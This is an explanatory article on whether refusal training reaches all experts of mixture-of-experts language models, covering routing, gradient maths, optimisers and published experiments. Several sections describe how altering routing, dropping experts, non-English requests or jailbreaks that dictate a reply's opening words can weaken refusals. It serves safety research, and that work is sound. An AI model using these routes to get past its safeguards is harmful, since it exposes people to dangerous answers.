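# Does safety training reach every expert of a mixture-of-experts language model?

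## How experts are selected and how a model is trained to refuse

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only a small part of its parameters to process each token (a word or a fragment of a word). Some or all of its layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small network called the router selects a few of them for each token. This design lets developers build a large model that runs with about the same amount of computation as a much smaller one, and many of the largest current models use it.

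Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests. This safety training comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, and it uses far less data. Because each token runs through only a few experts, safety training changes some experts a great deal and others hardly at all. Some researchers think an expert that safety training seldom used keeps the behaviour it acquired in pre-training, and that this behaviour can appear when a request uses that expert. Others think refusal depends mostly on parts of the network that every token passes through, so those experts make little difference.

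### One token in one layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token by itself. Each step adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with a router and several smaller feed-forward networks, called experts.

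OLMoE, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a good example because its developers published the weights, the training data and the code. It has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active on any one token, and each layer has 64 experts, of which k = 8 run. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, give the output of the layer's experts as

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \; E_i(x)$$

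Here x is the token's vector, r(x) is the router's list of 64 scores, and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The layer then adds y to the residual stream.

In the request "How do I reset my password?", the router multiplies the vector for the token "password" by a learned matrix to get 64 scores, one for each expert. The softmax function turns these into 64 positive weights that sum to 1. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the eight largest weights are 0.20, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04, and the ninth is 0.03. Top-k selection keeps the eight experts with the largest weights and drops the other 56, including the ninth. A single layer allows about 4.4 billion different sets of eight. The eight selected experts each process the same vector, and the layer multiplies each output by its weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the residual stream. The eight weights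 sum to only 0.67, and OLMoE leaves them that way, while some other models rescale them to sum to 1. The next layer makes a new selection with its own router and its own 64 experts.

During training, the algorithm computes a correction, called the gradient, for every weight used in a prediction. The 56 experts that did not run get no correction from this token. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives that, across a whole dataset, an expert's average correction scales with the share of tokens for which the router selects it. This share is the expert's routing probability, and it is always specific to a particular body of text. The router is a partial exception. OLMoE applies the softmax to all 64 scores before selecting experts, so a token can change the router's weights for an expert that it never ran. Every token uses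 attention, so the attention weights get corrections from every token.

Some models add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router chooses. The others are then routed experts. In the form that He and colleagues use, the output becomes

$$h = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\, E_i(x) \;+\; \sum_{j} E^{\text{shared}}_j(x)$$

where g_i(x) is the router's weight for routed expert i, or zero if the router did not select it, and the shared experts enter at a fixed weight. The hope is that a shared expert will absorb what all text has in common and leave the routed experts free to specialise. OLMoE has none. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer of 32 routed experts, four of them active, with a layer of 31 routed experts, three active, plus one shared expert. The shared expert made performance slightly worse, probably because it cut the number of possible combinations from 35,960 to 4,495.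 For safety training, though, a shared expert has an obvious attraction: every token of the training data runs through it.

Larger models are sparser still. Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion total parameters, 52 billion of them active, in its November 2026 documentation. Its page for the October preview gave 49 billion active. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, the higher figure also counts the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens to vectors and back. Maier describes a layout of 128 routed experts, four of them active, plus one shared expert. With perfectly even routing, each routed expert in such a layer would run on about 3% of tokens, compared with 12.5% in OLMoE.

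### Load balancing and what it leaves uneven

Routers do not spread tokens evenly by default. An expert that gets a few more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it even more. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of their model without any countermeasure to this imbalance. In the first layer, all tokens initially went to a single expert. A second expert later received some of them, but the other experts stayed nearly idle while still taking up memory.

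The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{LB} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens in the batch for which the router selects expert i, and P_i is the share of the router's total weight that expert i receives over the batch. The sum is large when a few experts receive most of the tokens and most of the router's weight, so minimising it pushes the router to use the experts more evenly. OLMoE adds this term to its main loss with a weight of 0.01. DeepSeek's recent models rely instead on a bias for each expert, which the router adds to the expert's score when selecting experts but leaves out when weighting their outputs. Raising the bias of an idle expert brings it more tokens. He and colleagues use such a bias for the opposite purpose in fine-tuning, to push experts that matter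 less to the task towards inactivity.

A model can use its experts evenly over a whole batch but very unevenly on each kind of text in it. Suppose that half of a batch is web pages and half is scientific papers, and that one expert runs on 25% of the web tokens and none of the scientific ones. It runs on 12.5% of the batch, which is its fair share in OLMoE, so the load-balancing loss does not penalize this uneven use.

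OLMoE uses its experts more unevenly on some kinds of text than on others. With eight experts per token, the formula gives 8 when use is perfectly even. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 9.1 on C4, a general crawl of the web, but 13.9 on code from GitHub and 14.5 on Wikipedia. On scientific papers from arXiv, one expert in the lowest layer ran on nearly every token. Mixtral, an older model from Mistral, stayed close to even on every kind of text they tried, perhaps because its experts began as copies of one network. Still, uneven use is common. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six models and identified the experts with a disproportionate share of the neurons that matter for one domain, such as medicine or code. Depending on the model, those experts' share of the routing was 3.65 to 26.01 percentage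 points higher on their own domain than on the others.

Harmful requests and refusals are also a particular kind of text, so load balancing in pre-training does not guarantee that they will spread evenly over the experts.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training starts from a pre-trained model and safety data, which pairs harmful requests with the responses the developers want. Training methods differ in whose text the experts process, and this affects which experts the training corrects.

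In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the response, often a short refusal, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens given the request. Training updates only the experts that the router selects for tokens in the request and the supplied response. An expert that the router would select only in the middle of a long harmful answer is not updated by this data.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. If the rejected answer is harmful, training also adjusts the experts that run on harmful text.

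In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader, often another model, scores them. The experts that run during training therefore depend on what the model already tends to write. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variety, samples several answers to each request and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Once all the sampled answers to a request are refusals with the same score, none is above average, and the scores produce no further correction.

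In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried all three kinds of training on two mixture-of-experts models and tested the results on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. On one jailbreak benchmark, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave safe answers 43.4% of the time before this training, 77.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.6% after a method that uses DPO, and 44.1% after GRPO. Qwen3-30B-A3B started at 75.3% and reached 95.0%, 98.6% and 94.4% with the same three methods. How much refusal a method produces therefore depends on the model.

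Developers often combine methods. OLMoE went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, mainly for general helpfulness rather than safety. Muennighoff and colleagues switched off the load-balancing loss for both stages because the model scored slightly better without it (an average of 57.7 against 57.1 on their benchmarks after DPO). The router did not drift back towards a few favoured experts. On the fine-tuning data, the balance measure went from 12.22 to 12.16, where 8 would be even. They suspect that the router settles early, since up to about 60% of its top-eight choices after 1% of pre-training already matched those of the finished model. If safety data behaves like their fine-tuning data, pre-training has largely fixed the router's preferences before safety training starts.

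After training, developers normally publish a refusal rate for the whole model. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, an average over the cyber-related prompts of three benchmarks. The preview version, before three more weeks of reinforcement learning, refused 95%. Such a figure averages over the experts that the prompts used, so an expert they seldom used barely affects it.

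### Three meanings of "reach"

"Safety training reached an expert" can mean that training updated the expert's weights, that the model behaves safely when the expert runs, or that the expert contributes to refusal. Researchers can check for an update by comparing the expert's weights before and after training. They can check for safe behaviour by collecting harmful requests on which the router selects the expert and judging the model's answers. They can check whether the expert contributes to refusal by switching it off and seeing whether the model refuses less often.

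The three checks can disagree completely. The experts and numbers in this table are invented.

| Expert | Did safety training update its weights? | Harmful requests refused when it runs | Same requests refused with it switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| B | No | 98% | 98% |
| C | No | 60% | 35% |

Expert A processed plenty of safety data and training changed its weights, but the change affected, say, the politeness of the replies. The model still complies with four in ten harmful requests, and removing A does not change that rate.

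Expert B never ran on safety data. The model still refuses because attention and the experts in other layers have already written the information needed for a refusal into the residual stream, and B's output does not disrupt it.

Expert C did not run on safety data either. During pre-training it came to respond to the names of toxic chemicals, and later layers, which safety training did change, now use that signal to trigger refusals. Removing C lowers the refusal rate by 25 percentage points. But even when C runs, the rate is only 60%, which is too low to call the model's behavior safe.

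A researcher who looked only at weight updates would pass A and flag B and C. If the concern is the model's behavior, that verdict is wrong for two of the three experts. The middle column is also harder to interpret because a layer like OLMoE's runs eight experts at once. "Safe when B runs" therefore describes B with the experts that usually run alongside it, and the rate could change with a different seven.

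### Rarely routed experts and low-exposure experts

An expert can be idle during safety training because the router selects it for almost no text of any kind, or because the router does not select it for safety data in particular. A rarely routed expert is a routed expert with a low routing probability on ordinary text. A low-exposure expert ran on few or no safety-data tokens, regardless of how often it runs on other text.

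Exposure is the number of safety-data tokens on which an expert ran during training. It equals the number of safety tokens processed times the expert's average routing probability on those tokens, and doesn't depend on the expert's routing probability on ordinary text. With two million tokens of safety data, an even share in OLMoE would be 250,000 tokens per expert. An expert that the router selects for one safety token in 10,000 would get 200.

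How often an expert runs in general can differ from how often it runs on safety data. In OLMoE's seventh layer, Muennighoff and colleagues found an expert that is the router's top choice for many characters outside the Latin alphabet, including Cyrillic and Devanagari letters. It presumably runs constantly on Russian text, but it would run very little on safety data written in English, so its exposure would be low. An expert that specialised in explosives would seldom run on ordinary text, yet it might run often on safety data.

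Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish experts that are dormant on safety queries from experts that are dormant on general ones. They found that safety queries use a narrower set of experts than general queries do. When they ranked the experts again on a mixture of the two kinds of query, experts from the bottom of the safety ranking rose markedly, while those from the bottom of the general ranking stayed at the very bottom. Many of the experts that are dormant on safety queries are therefore used regularly on other text.

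That makes low exposure the more pressing of the two conditions. An expert that rarely runs can affect few answers in ordinary use, whatever its weights contain. But an expert that has low exposure and is often used for ordinary requests will also run on harmful requests that are similar enough to those for the router to select it.

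## The case that safety training misses some experts

An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so safety training may miss some experts. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* that safety training has left the experts of current models unevenly trained for this reason. The strength of the argument depends on how often the router selects an expert for safety data, how much safety data there is, and what the training algorithm does with small, irregular gradients.

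### The gradient of an expert that did not run

Take one token x in one layer. Write ℓ for the loss, h(x) for the layer's output and θ_i for the weights of expert i. If the router selects expert i, the gradient for its weights is

$$Z_i(x) = g_i(x) \, \big[\nabla_{\theta_i} E_i(x)\big]^{\top} \, \nabla_{h}\, \ell$$

Here g_i(x) is the router's weight for expert i, the factor in brackets is how much the expert's output changes with its weights, and the last factor is how much the loss changes with the layer's output. If the router does not select expert i, the expert's output does not enter h(x), so changing its weights cannot change the loss on this token and their gradient is exactly zero.

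*Router Drift Control* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, derives the same zero gradient for models that rescale the selected weights to sum to 1. In those models, the router's score for an unselected expert also gets no gradient, so training on a token can lower the scores of experts the token used but cannot directly raise the score of one it did not use. OLMoE applies the softmax before selection, so training on a token can directly raise an unused expert's score.

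To get the average gradient over a dataset, He and colleagues multiply Z_i by an indicator that equals 1 when the router selects the expert and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{i \in S(x)\}\, Z_i(x)\big] = p_i \; \mathbb{E}\big[Z_i(x) \mid i \in S(x)\big]$$

S(x) is the set of selected experts, and p_i is the expert's routing probability on the training data. The right-hand side is p_i times the expert's mean gradient on the tokens it processed. An expert with p_i = 1/10,000 gets a zero gradient from 9,999 of every 10,000 tokens, so its average gradient is one ten-thousandth of its mean gradient when selected. A shared expert processes every token, so p_i = 1 and its average gradient is not reduced.

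The mean gradient when selected also differs between experts. An expert that processes few tokens may get a large gradient from each, because the model predicts those tokens badly. But an expert that ranks just high enough to be selected has a small router weight, which reduces its gradient. In the "password" example, the top expert had a weight of 0.20 and the eighth had a weight of 0.04, so all else equal, the eighth would get a fifth of the gradient.

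He and colleagues also measured gradients during fine-tuning. Their method designates a few "condenser" experts, which run on every token with a weight that the router sets. These had consistently larger gradients than the ordinary routed experts, which fits the formula. But this is a loose test, because it compares two group averages rather than experts with different values of p, and because the method picks its condensers from experts that training already uses consistently.

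### What 750,000 tokens cover

Suppose a developer has 5,000 safety examples of 150 tokens each, or 750,000 tokens. In a layer like OLMoE's, an expert with an even share processes 1 in 8 tokens, or about 93,750 of them. An expert that the router picks for 1 in 10,000 tokens processes about 75. An expert that it picks for 1 in a million would process an average of 0.75 tokens, and has about a 47% chance of processing none.

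These are expected values, and the actual counts vary. He and colleagues treat training as a series of T tokens and write N_i(T) for the number on which expert i runs, which has an expected value of T × p_i. They then apply a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of many independent yes-or-no events is likely to fall below its expected value:

$$\Pr\big(N_i(T) \le (1-\delta)\,T p_i\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\, T p_i\right)$$

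Here δ is the shortfall as a fraction of the expected count, between 0 and 1. For the expert with an expected count of 75 tokens, the chance of receiving half that or fewer is at most exp(−9.4), or about 1 in 12,000. For the expert with an expected count of 93,750, the chance of falling at least 1% short is below 1%. The bound is loose when the expected count is small. For the expert with an expected count of 0.75, it shows only that the chance of receiving no tokens is at most 69%.

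The inequality bounds only the chance that an expert processes far fewer tokens than expected. Showing that training misses some experts requires a bound on the chance that an expert with a tiny p_i processes far more than expected. By Markov's inequality, the chance that expert i processes at least a tokens is at most T × p_i / a, so the expert with a p_i of one in a million has at most a 7.5% chance of processing ten or more.

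Unlike the Chernoff bound, Markov's inequality also holds when the events depend on each other. He and colleagues acknowledge that routing decisions are not strictly independent. Neighbouring tokens usually share a subject, so an expert that runs on one token of an example will often run on several more. Suppose an expert runs on 15 tokens of every example in which it appears. The 75 tokens of the 1-in-10,000 expert then come from about five examples. The expected count for the one-in-a-million expert is still 0.75 tokens, but its chance of processing none rises from 47% to about 95%. Clustering therefore strengthens the case that safety training misses some experts completely.

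Repeating the data helps less than the formula suggests, because every pass contains the same text. If no example led the router to select an expert in the first pass, none will in the second, unless training has changed the routing in between. For three passes, T is 2.25 million, and the formula, which assumes independent tokens, gives the one-in-a-million expert about an 11% chance of processing none. New examples do help, and with a hundred times as much varied safety data, the same expert would process 75 tokens on average.

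### From tokens to training steps

Developers average the gradient over a batch of tokens and update the model once per batch. With 50,000 tokens per batch, the 750,000 tokens make 15 steps. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (Everett and Paquette, 2026) gives the chance that at least one sample in a batch of B activates a given feature as 1 − (1 − p)^B, where p is the chance that a single sample does. Everett and Paquette model rare words, but they note that expert routing can produce similarly sparse gradients. If tokens are independent, the formula gives the following for the three experts.

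| Routing probability on safety data | Tokens in all 15 steps | Tokens per step | Chance of a gradient in a given step | Expected steps with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 93,750 | 6,250 | nearly 100% | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75 | 5 | 99.3% | 14.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.7 |

The expert that receives 1 in 10,000 tokens sees very little of the training data, but it still gets a gradient in almost every step. This is a serious problem for the simple argument that an expert with few tokens goes untrained. Only experts that receive well below 1 in 50,000 tokens go without a gradient in most steps. Clustering makes missed steps more common. If the 1-in-10,000 expert's tokens come in groups of 15, only about four of the 15 steps contain any.

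The gradients that do reach rarely used experts are noisy. An average over 5 tokens has about 35 times as much random error as an average over 6,250, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. *Excitation* (Shaier, 2026) argues that in mixture-of-experts training generally, rarely used experts get sporadic updates that are prone to small-sample noise, while standard optimisers treat all parameters alike. However, its method enlarges the updates of heavily used experts and, in one version, shrinks those of little-used ones. In an image-classification test that treated single neurons as experts, boosting the little-used ones instead gave worse accuracy than leaving the updates unchanged. A developer who used the method for safety training might well improve benchmark scores while widening the gap in exposure between heavily used and little-used experts.

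A small effective batch is not necessarily a problem. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) calculates that with 8 of 256 experts active and perfectly even routing, each expert processes 3.125% of the batch, and describes this regime as generally easier to optimise. But in a 50,000-token batch, that share is still about 1,560 tokens, and averaging 1,560 gradients is far more reliable than averaging five.

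Developers disagree about whether to adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to fit these smaller batches. In *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), Tencent reports giving its model's routed experts a lower learning rate than the shared expert because their batches are smaller. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that scaling expert learning rates by sparsity did not help. Both results concern pre-training. If a developer also used the lower rate in safety training, the routed experts would change less for a given gradient.

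### How the optimiser treats small gradients

The formula from He and colleagues describes the gradient, but the optimiser decides how far the weights move. With plain gradient descent, the step is proportional to the gradient, so a gradient 1,000 times smaller moves a weight 1,000 times less. Most language models train with some version of Adam, which computes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

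where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a gradient of 1 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.001, both move by η per step. The small gradient appears in the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels. Adam therefore removes most of the attenuation by p when an expert's gradients are small but steady. Everett and Paquette cite an argument that this is the reason Adam outperforms plain gradient descent on language models, where rare words would otherwise learn slowly.

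Noise does not cancel. When gradients point in different directions from step to step, their average m shrinks but the average of their squares does not. Let c be the standard deviation of single-token gradients divided by their mean, and n the average number of tokens that the expert processes per step. If tokens are independent and the running averages have settled, the weight moves in the consistent direction by roughly

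$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1 + (1 + c^2)/n}}$$

per step. With c = 10, a value chosen for illustration, the 1-in-8 expert moves by 0.99η and the 1-in-10,000 expert by 0.22η. The difference in exposure was a factor of 1,250, and the difference in useful movement is a factor of about 4.6. On these assumptions, the 1-in-10,000 expert learns more slowly from safety data but is far from untouched.

The result for the one-in-a-million expert depends on whether any token reaches it. Suppose exactly one does, in the eighth of the 15 steps, and Adam starts with empty averages and its usual settings. That token moves each affected weight by about 0.5η in that step. Momentum, the part of the update that comes from earlier gradients, then keeps the weight moving in the same direction, for a total of about 2.8η by the end. A weight with a steady gradient moves 15η in the same run. A single token can therefore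 cause nearly a fifth as much movement as 93,750 tokens, provided its gradient, after division by the batch size, is still well above ε. But the direction of that movement comes from one word in one example, so there is little reason to expect the expert to learn anything general about refusal from it.

Everett and Paquette describe this drift for a simpler optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. On steps without a relevant sample, the stored momentum decays and the weights keep moving along old gradients. A longer memory would carry gradient information from one rare token to the next but also prolong the drift. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that, in a toy model where a few experts get most of the samples, Adam-like optimisers can diverge if the memory for gradients keeps lengthening during training while the memory for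 squared gradients stays fixed.

Whether idle experts move also depends on how the software stores them. According to PyTorch's documentation of *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimiser takes a step when the gradient is zero but skips the step when there is no gradient. Code that keeps all of a layer's experts in one array generally produces zero gradients for the idle ones, so they drift. Code that stores each expert separately may produce no gradient for an idle expert, which then stays where it is. In that case, the total movement in the single-token example would be 1η instead of 2.8η.

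Muon, a newer optimiser that some developers use for large mixture-of-experts models, evens out the size of updates more than Adam does. Vaidya, Vinod and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertMuon-Compass*, explain that it gives every update to a weight matrix nearly the same overall size, so all experts move by about the same amount per step, even when an update is only weakly aligned with the expert's current gradient. Their variant takes shorter steps for experts whose update and gradient disagree, and it leaves an expert unchanged when a batch has no tokens for it. They trained a small model on eight languages, either shuffled together or in blocks of one language at a time. The variant barely differed from Muon on the shuffled data but did better in all eight languages on the blocked data. Misdirected updates seem to do the most harm when the text that experts receive changes abruptly, as it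 may when safety training begins. The study measured language-modelling loss and did not test refusal.

Weight decay can also change an expert that processed no safety data, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) notes that both weight decay and momentum can update parameters whose current gradient is zero. The amount is usually trivial in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each weight shrinks by one part in a million per step, or 0.0015% over 15 steps. This shrinkage has nothing to do with refusal, so a measured change in an expert's weights is weak evidence that the expert learned from safety data.

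Gradient clipping does little to help or hurt a low-exposure expert. When the combined size of all gradients exceeds a limit, the usual method divides every gradient by the same number. If the combined size is 4 and the limit is 1, the gradients of busy and low-exposure experts all shrink to a quarter of their size, so the ratio between them stays the same. Under Adam, a reduction that is the same at every step cancels out of the update.

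### Which tokens and which weights take part

Exposure counts every safety token an expert processed, but these tokens don't all supply the same training signal. Supervised fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the response. Tao and colleagues point out that the request's tokens then still pass through the router and the experts, but the model gets no direct penalty for predicting them badly.

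Experts that ran on the request can still get gradients indirectly. The response tokens attend to the request tokens, so an error in the response sends a gradient back through attention to what earlier layers computed for the request. No attention layer comes after the experts in the last layer, so they get no gradient from the request except at its final token, which predicts the first token of the response.

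Computing the loss only on the response strengthens the case for missed experts. Refusals contain similar apologies and offers of help, so their tokens probably use a limited set of experts. The dangerous subject matter appears mostly in the request. If 100 of the 150 tokens in each example belong to the request, only 250,000 of the 750,000 tokens carry a direct loss, and an expert that responds to the names of explosives might receive none of those. In an earlier layer, that expert would still learn something through attention. In the last layer, it would learn almost nothing, even if it processed thousands of tokens.

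Developers can also freeze parts of the model, which excludes those weights from training. If they freeze the router, its weights stay as they were after pre-training. The selected experts still train, and the selection can still shift a little because changes in earlier layers alter the vectors that the router receives. If the router is trainable, safety training might send harmful requests to different experts instead of correcting the experts that processed them before. ESFT, a fine-tuning method that He and colleagues use as a comparison, trains the experts most active on a task and freezes the less active ones. Safety training with ESFT would be certain to miss some experts, because the frozen ones would keep their pre-training weights however many safety tokens they processed.

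In the extreme case, safety training changes no expert's weights at all. This happens when a developer freezes the original model and trains only adapters, which are small sets of new weights commonly added only to attention. If the model still learns to refuse, the refusals must come from attention, which affects both the vectors that experts receive and the experts that the router selects. If every expert needed safety training, such a model would refuse unreliably.

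### The coverage hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues argue that routers use experts unevenly across subjects, so safety training concentrates in a subset of experts, and requests that reach poorly trained experts can get unsafe answers. Their main evidence is that changing a model's routing can make it answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They also offer another explanation, that refusal depends on a few features in particular layers. That explanation would hold even if every expert had processed plenty of safety data, so their results do not show that low exposure is the cause. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) similarly reports that safety fine-tuning can raise a model's harmlessness rate while leaving certain experts uncorrected.

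The hypothesis assumes that low-exposure experts affect the model's behavior. This is plausible, since He and colleagues found that removing rarely used experts noticeably lowers performance. But that finding doesn't show that these experts make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The case also depends on harmful requests in actual use differing from the safety data. If both led to the same routing, the one-in-a-million expert would run on one in a million tokens of the harmful exchanges, and only about one in 2,200 exchanges of 450 tokens would involve it. Any single expert of this kind would then pose little risk. The concern becomes serious when p is much higher for a harmful request than for the safety data, as it would be for OLMoE's Cyrillic expert if the safety data is in English and the request is in Russian.

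Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to expose rarely activated experts to safety data, but leave testing them to future work. The first is a coverage objective, an extra training term that rewards spreading safety data over more experts. It could resemble the load-balancing loss but be calculated only on safety data. The second is to randomise some of the routing during safety training.

A little randomness in routing would raise the counts substantially. Suppose that in a layer with 64 experts, on 1% of the 750,000 safety tokens, training replaces the router's eighth choice with an expert drawn at random from the 56 it did not select. This adds about 134 tokens for an expert the router would never have chosen, which is more than the 1-in-10,000 expert gets from ordinary routing. But those tokens come from requests that the router would normally send elsewhere. The Cyrillic expert would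 train on English requests about weapons, and it might learn to handle those without changing what it does with Russian ones. A coverage objective that moves English tokens to that expert has the same weakness. Adding harmful requests in Russian to the safety data would give the expert more training on the kind of text the router normally sends it.

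## The case that a model can be safe without training every expert

When an expert that safety training missed runs, the layer adds its output to the outputs of attention, any shared experts and the other selected experts, all of which safety training may have changed. If those components together produce the refusal, the model will still refuse unless the missed expert's contribution is unusually large.

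### One term in a long sum

The residual stream is a running total, so the vector from which the model predicts its next token is a sum. Earlier research on dense models, which have no router and use all their weights on every token, found that refusal depends largely on how far this vector points in one particular direction. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, build on that work and call it the refusal direction. Some researchers think refusal needs several directions, but the argument works in much the same way with several. Write u for the refusal direction. The model's refusal score on a token is then roughly

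$$s = u \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( u \cdot a_\ell + \sum_{j} u \cdot E^{\text{shared}}_{\ell j} + \sum_{i \in S_\ell} g_{\ell i}\; u \cdot E_{\ell i} \Big)$$

Here x_0 is the token's initial vector, a_ℓ is the output of attention in layer ℓ, S_ℓ is the set of experts the router selects in that layer, and g is the weight the router gives each one. In this simplified picture, the model refuses when s is above a threshold. OLMoE has 16 layers and selects eight experts in each, so the sum for one token contains 128 terms from routed experts and 16 from attention.

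Suppose the threshold is 0 and everything except one low-exposure expert adds up to a score of 3. The expert ranks eighth, with a router weight of 0.04 as in the "password" example, and its output pushes towards compliance with a strength of 5. It lowers the score by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, to 2.8, so the model still refuses. The expert would need a push of 75 to turn the refusal into an answer by itself. If the router does not select the expert, its term is zero, whatever its parameters are.

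Shared experts strengthen the argument. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, whose outputs are added with a weight of 1, while the weights of its six selected routed experts sum to less than 1. A developer could aim safety training mainly at the shared experts.

The formula counts only an expert's direct contribution. The expert's output also changes the inputs to attention and to the experts in later layers, which may amplify or cancel that contribution. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much one expert matters.

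### Dropping the experts with the lowest weights

One such experiment removes the smallest terms from the sum and checks whether the model still refuses. Potraghloo and colleagues ran it because operators can speed up a mixture-of-experts model by running fewer experts per token, and they usually check only that the model stays accurate. The researchers kept only the top two thirds or three quarters of each token's selected experts. They gave seven models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The table gives the harmlessness rate, the share of requests that got no harmful answer according to Llama Guard 3, an automated safety classifier.

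| Model | Experts kept | Plain requests, all experts → fewer | Jailbreak, all experts → fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 92.4% → 92.4% | 53.4% → 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 87.7% → 84.3% | 56.4% → 49.8% |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 96.6% → 97.2% | 75.8% → 66.3% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 91.3% → 90.5% | 58.3% → 57.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 98.3% → 98.9% | 93.4% → 94.0% |
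| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 62.7% → 67.6% | 13.1% → 18.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | 98.7% → 98.7% | 90.0% → 94.2% |

On plain requests, no model's harmlessness rate fell by more than 3.4 percentage points. The summed-contributions argument predicts this, because small terms cannot matter much when the score is far above the threshold. The jailbreak presumably brings the score closer to the threshold, where small terms can change the outcome. Under the jailbreak, the rate fell clearly in three models, by 6.6 to 18.4 points, but rose in two others. Human annotators found smaller effects in the two models whose answers they checked. They counted 13.6 points more clearly harmful answers from Qwen1.5-MoE but only 2.5 points more from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an increase that could be due to chance.

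In the three affected models, the loss of total weight seems to have mattered more than which experts were removed. None of the three rescales the selected weights to sum to 1, so dropping experts also shrinks the combined expert output relative to the rest of the residual stream. Reducing the weight without removing any expert made all three models less safe. Removing the experts but making up the lost weight made only Qwen1.5-MoE less safe. This suggests that in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the lowest-ranked experts contributed little to refusal that the others could not supply.

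The experiment also supports the idea of a refusal score. Dropping experts moved the vector of the prompt's last token along the refusal direction, towards the vectors of harmless requests. In Qwen1.5-MoE, moving the vector back removed 97% of the increase in harmful answers that arose at the first token; in OLMoE, it removed 71%.

But an expert with a low weight on one token may have the highest weight on the next, so the dropped experts are not necessarily rarely routed or low-exposure ones. Dropping an expert also sets its term to zero, whereas a low-exposure expert that runs might push the model towards compliance. The results show that the model can refuse plain requests without the smallest terms, but not how it behaves when one of those terms pushes it towards compliance.

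### Refusal usually comes at the start

Training on short refusals does not update an expert that runs only in the middle of a long harmful answer. This gap may be harmless, because a model that refuses in its first sentence stops before that expert would run.

Potraghloo and colleagues found that the start of the response matters most. In Qwen1.5-MoE, dropping some of the selected experts turned 101 safe responses to the jailbreak into harmful ones, and 92 of these differed from the original response at the first token. When the researchers dropped experts only after the first generated token, harmful answers rose by at most 0.9 points in the three affected models. They propose protecting the first eight tokens. With this fix, harmful answers to 889 new requests rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 points without it.

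One exception is an eighth model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, in which the first token did not account for the increase. Another is a kind of jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the answer, so the model can refuse only by stopping partway through. With a jailbreak of this kind, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers rose by 12.5 points when it ran all the selected experts only at the start, and by 6.8 points when it ran fewer throughout. The experts that run in the middle of a harmful answer matter in this case, and safety data made up of short refusals would have trained them least.

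### Which parts of the network carry refusal

Evidence from dense models suggests that attention usually does not produce refusals without help from the experts, even though it processes every token. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. The hybrid refused 61 of them when all the feed-forward weights were copied, and 8 when all the attention weights were copied instead.

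In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the feed-forward weights are in the experts. If refusal is divided in the same way in such a model, safety training relies heavily on changing experts. But the experiment shows only where refusal ended up when training could change every weight. Training only the attention weights might still produce refusal.

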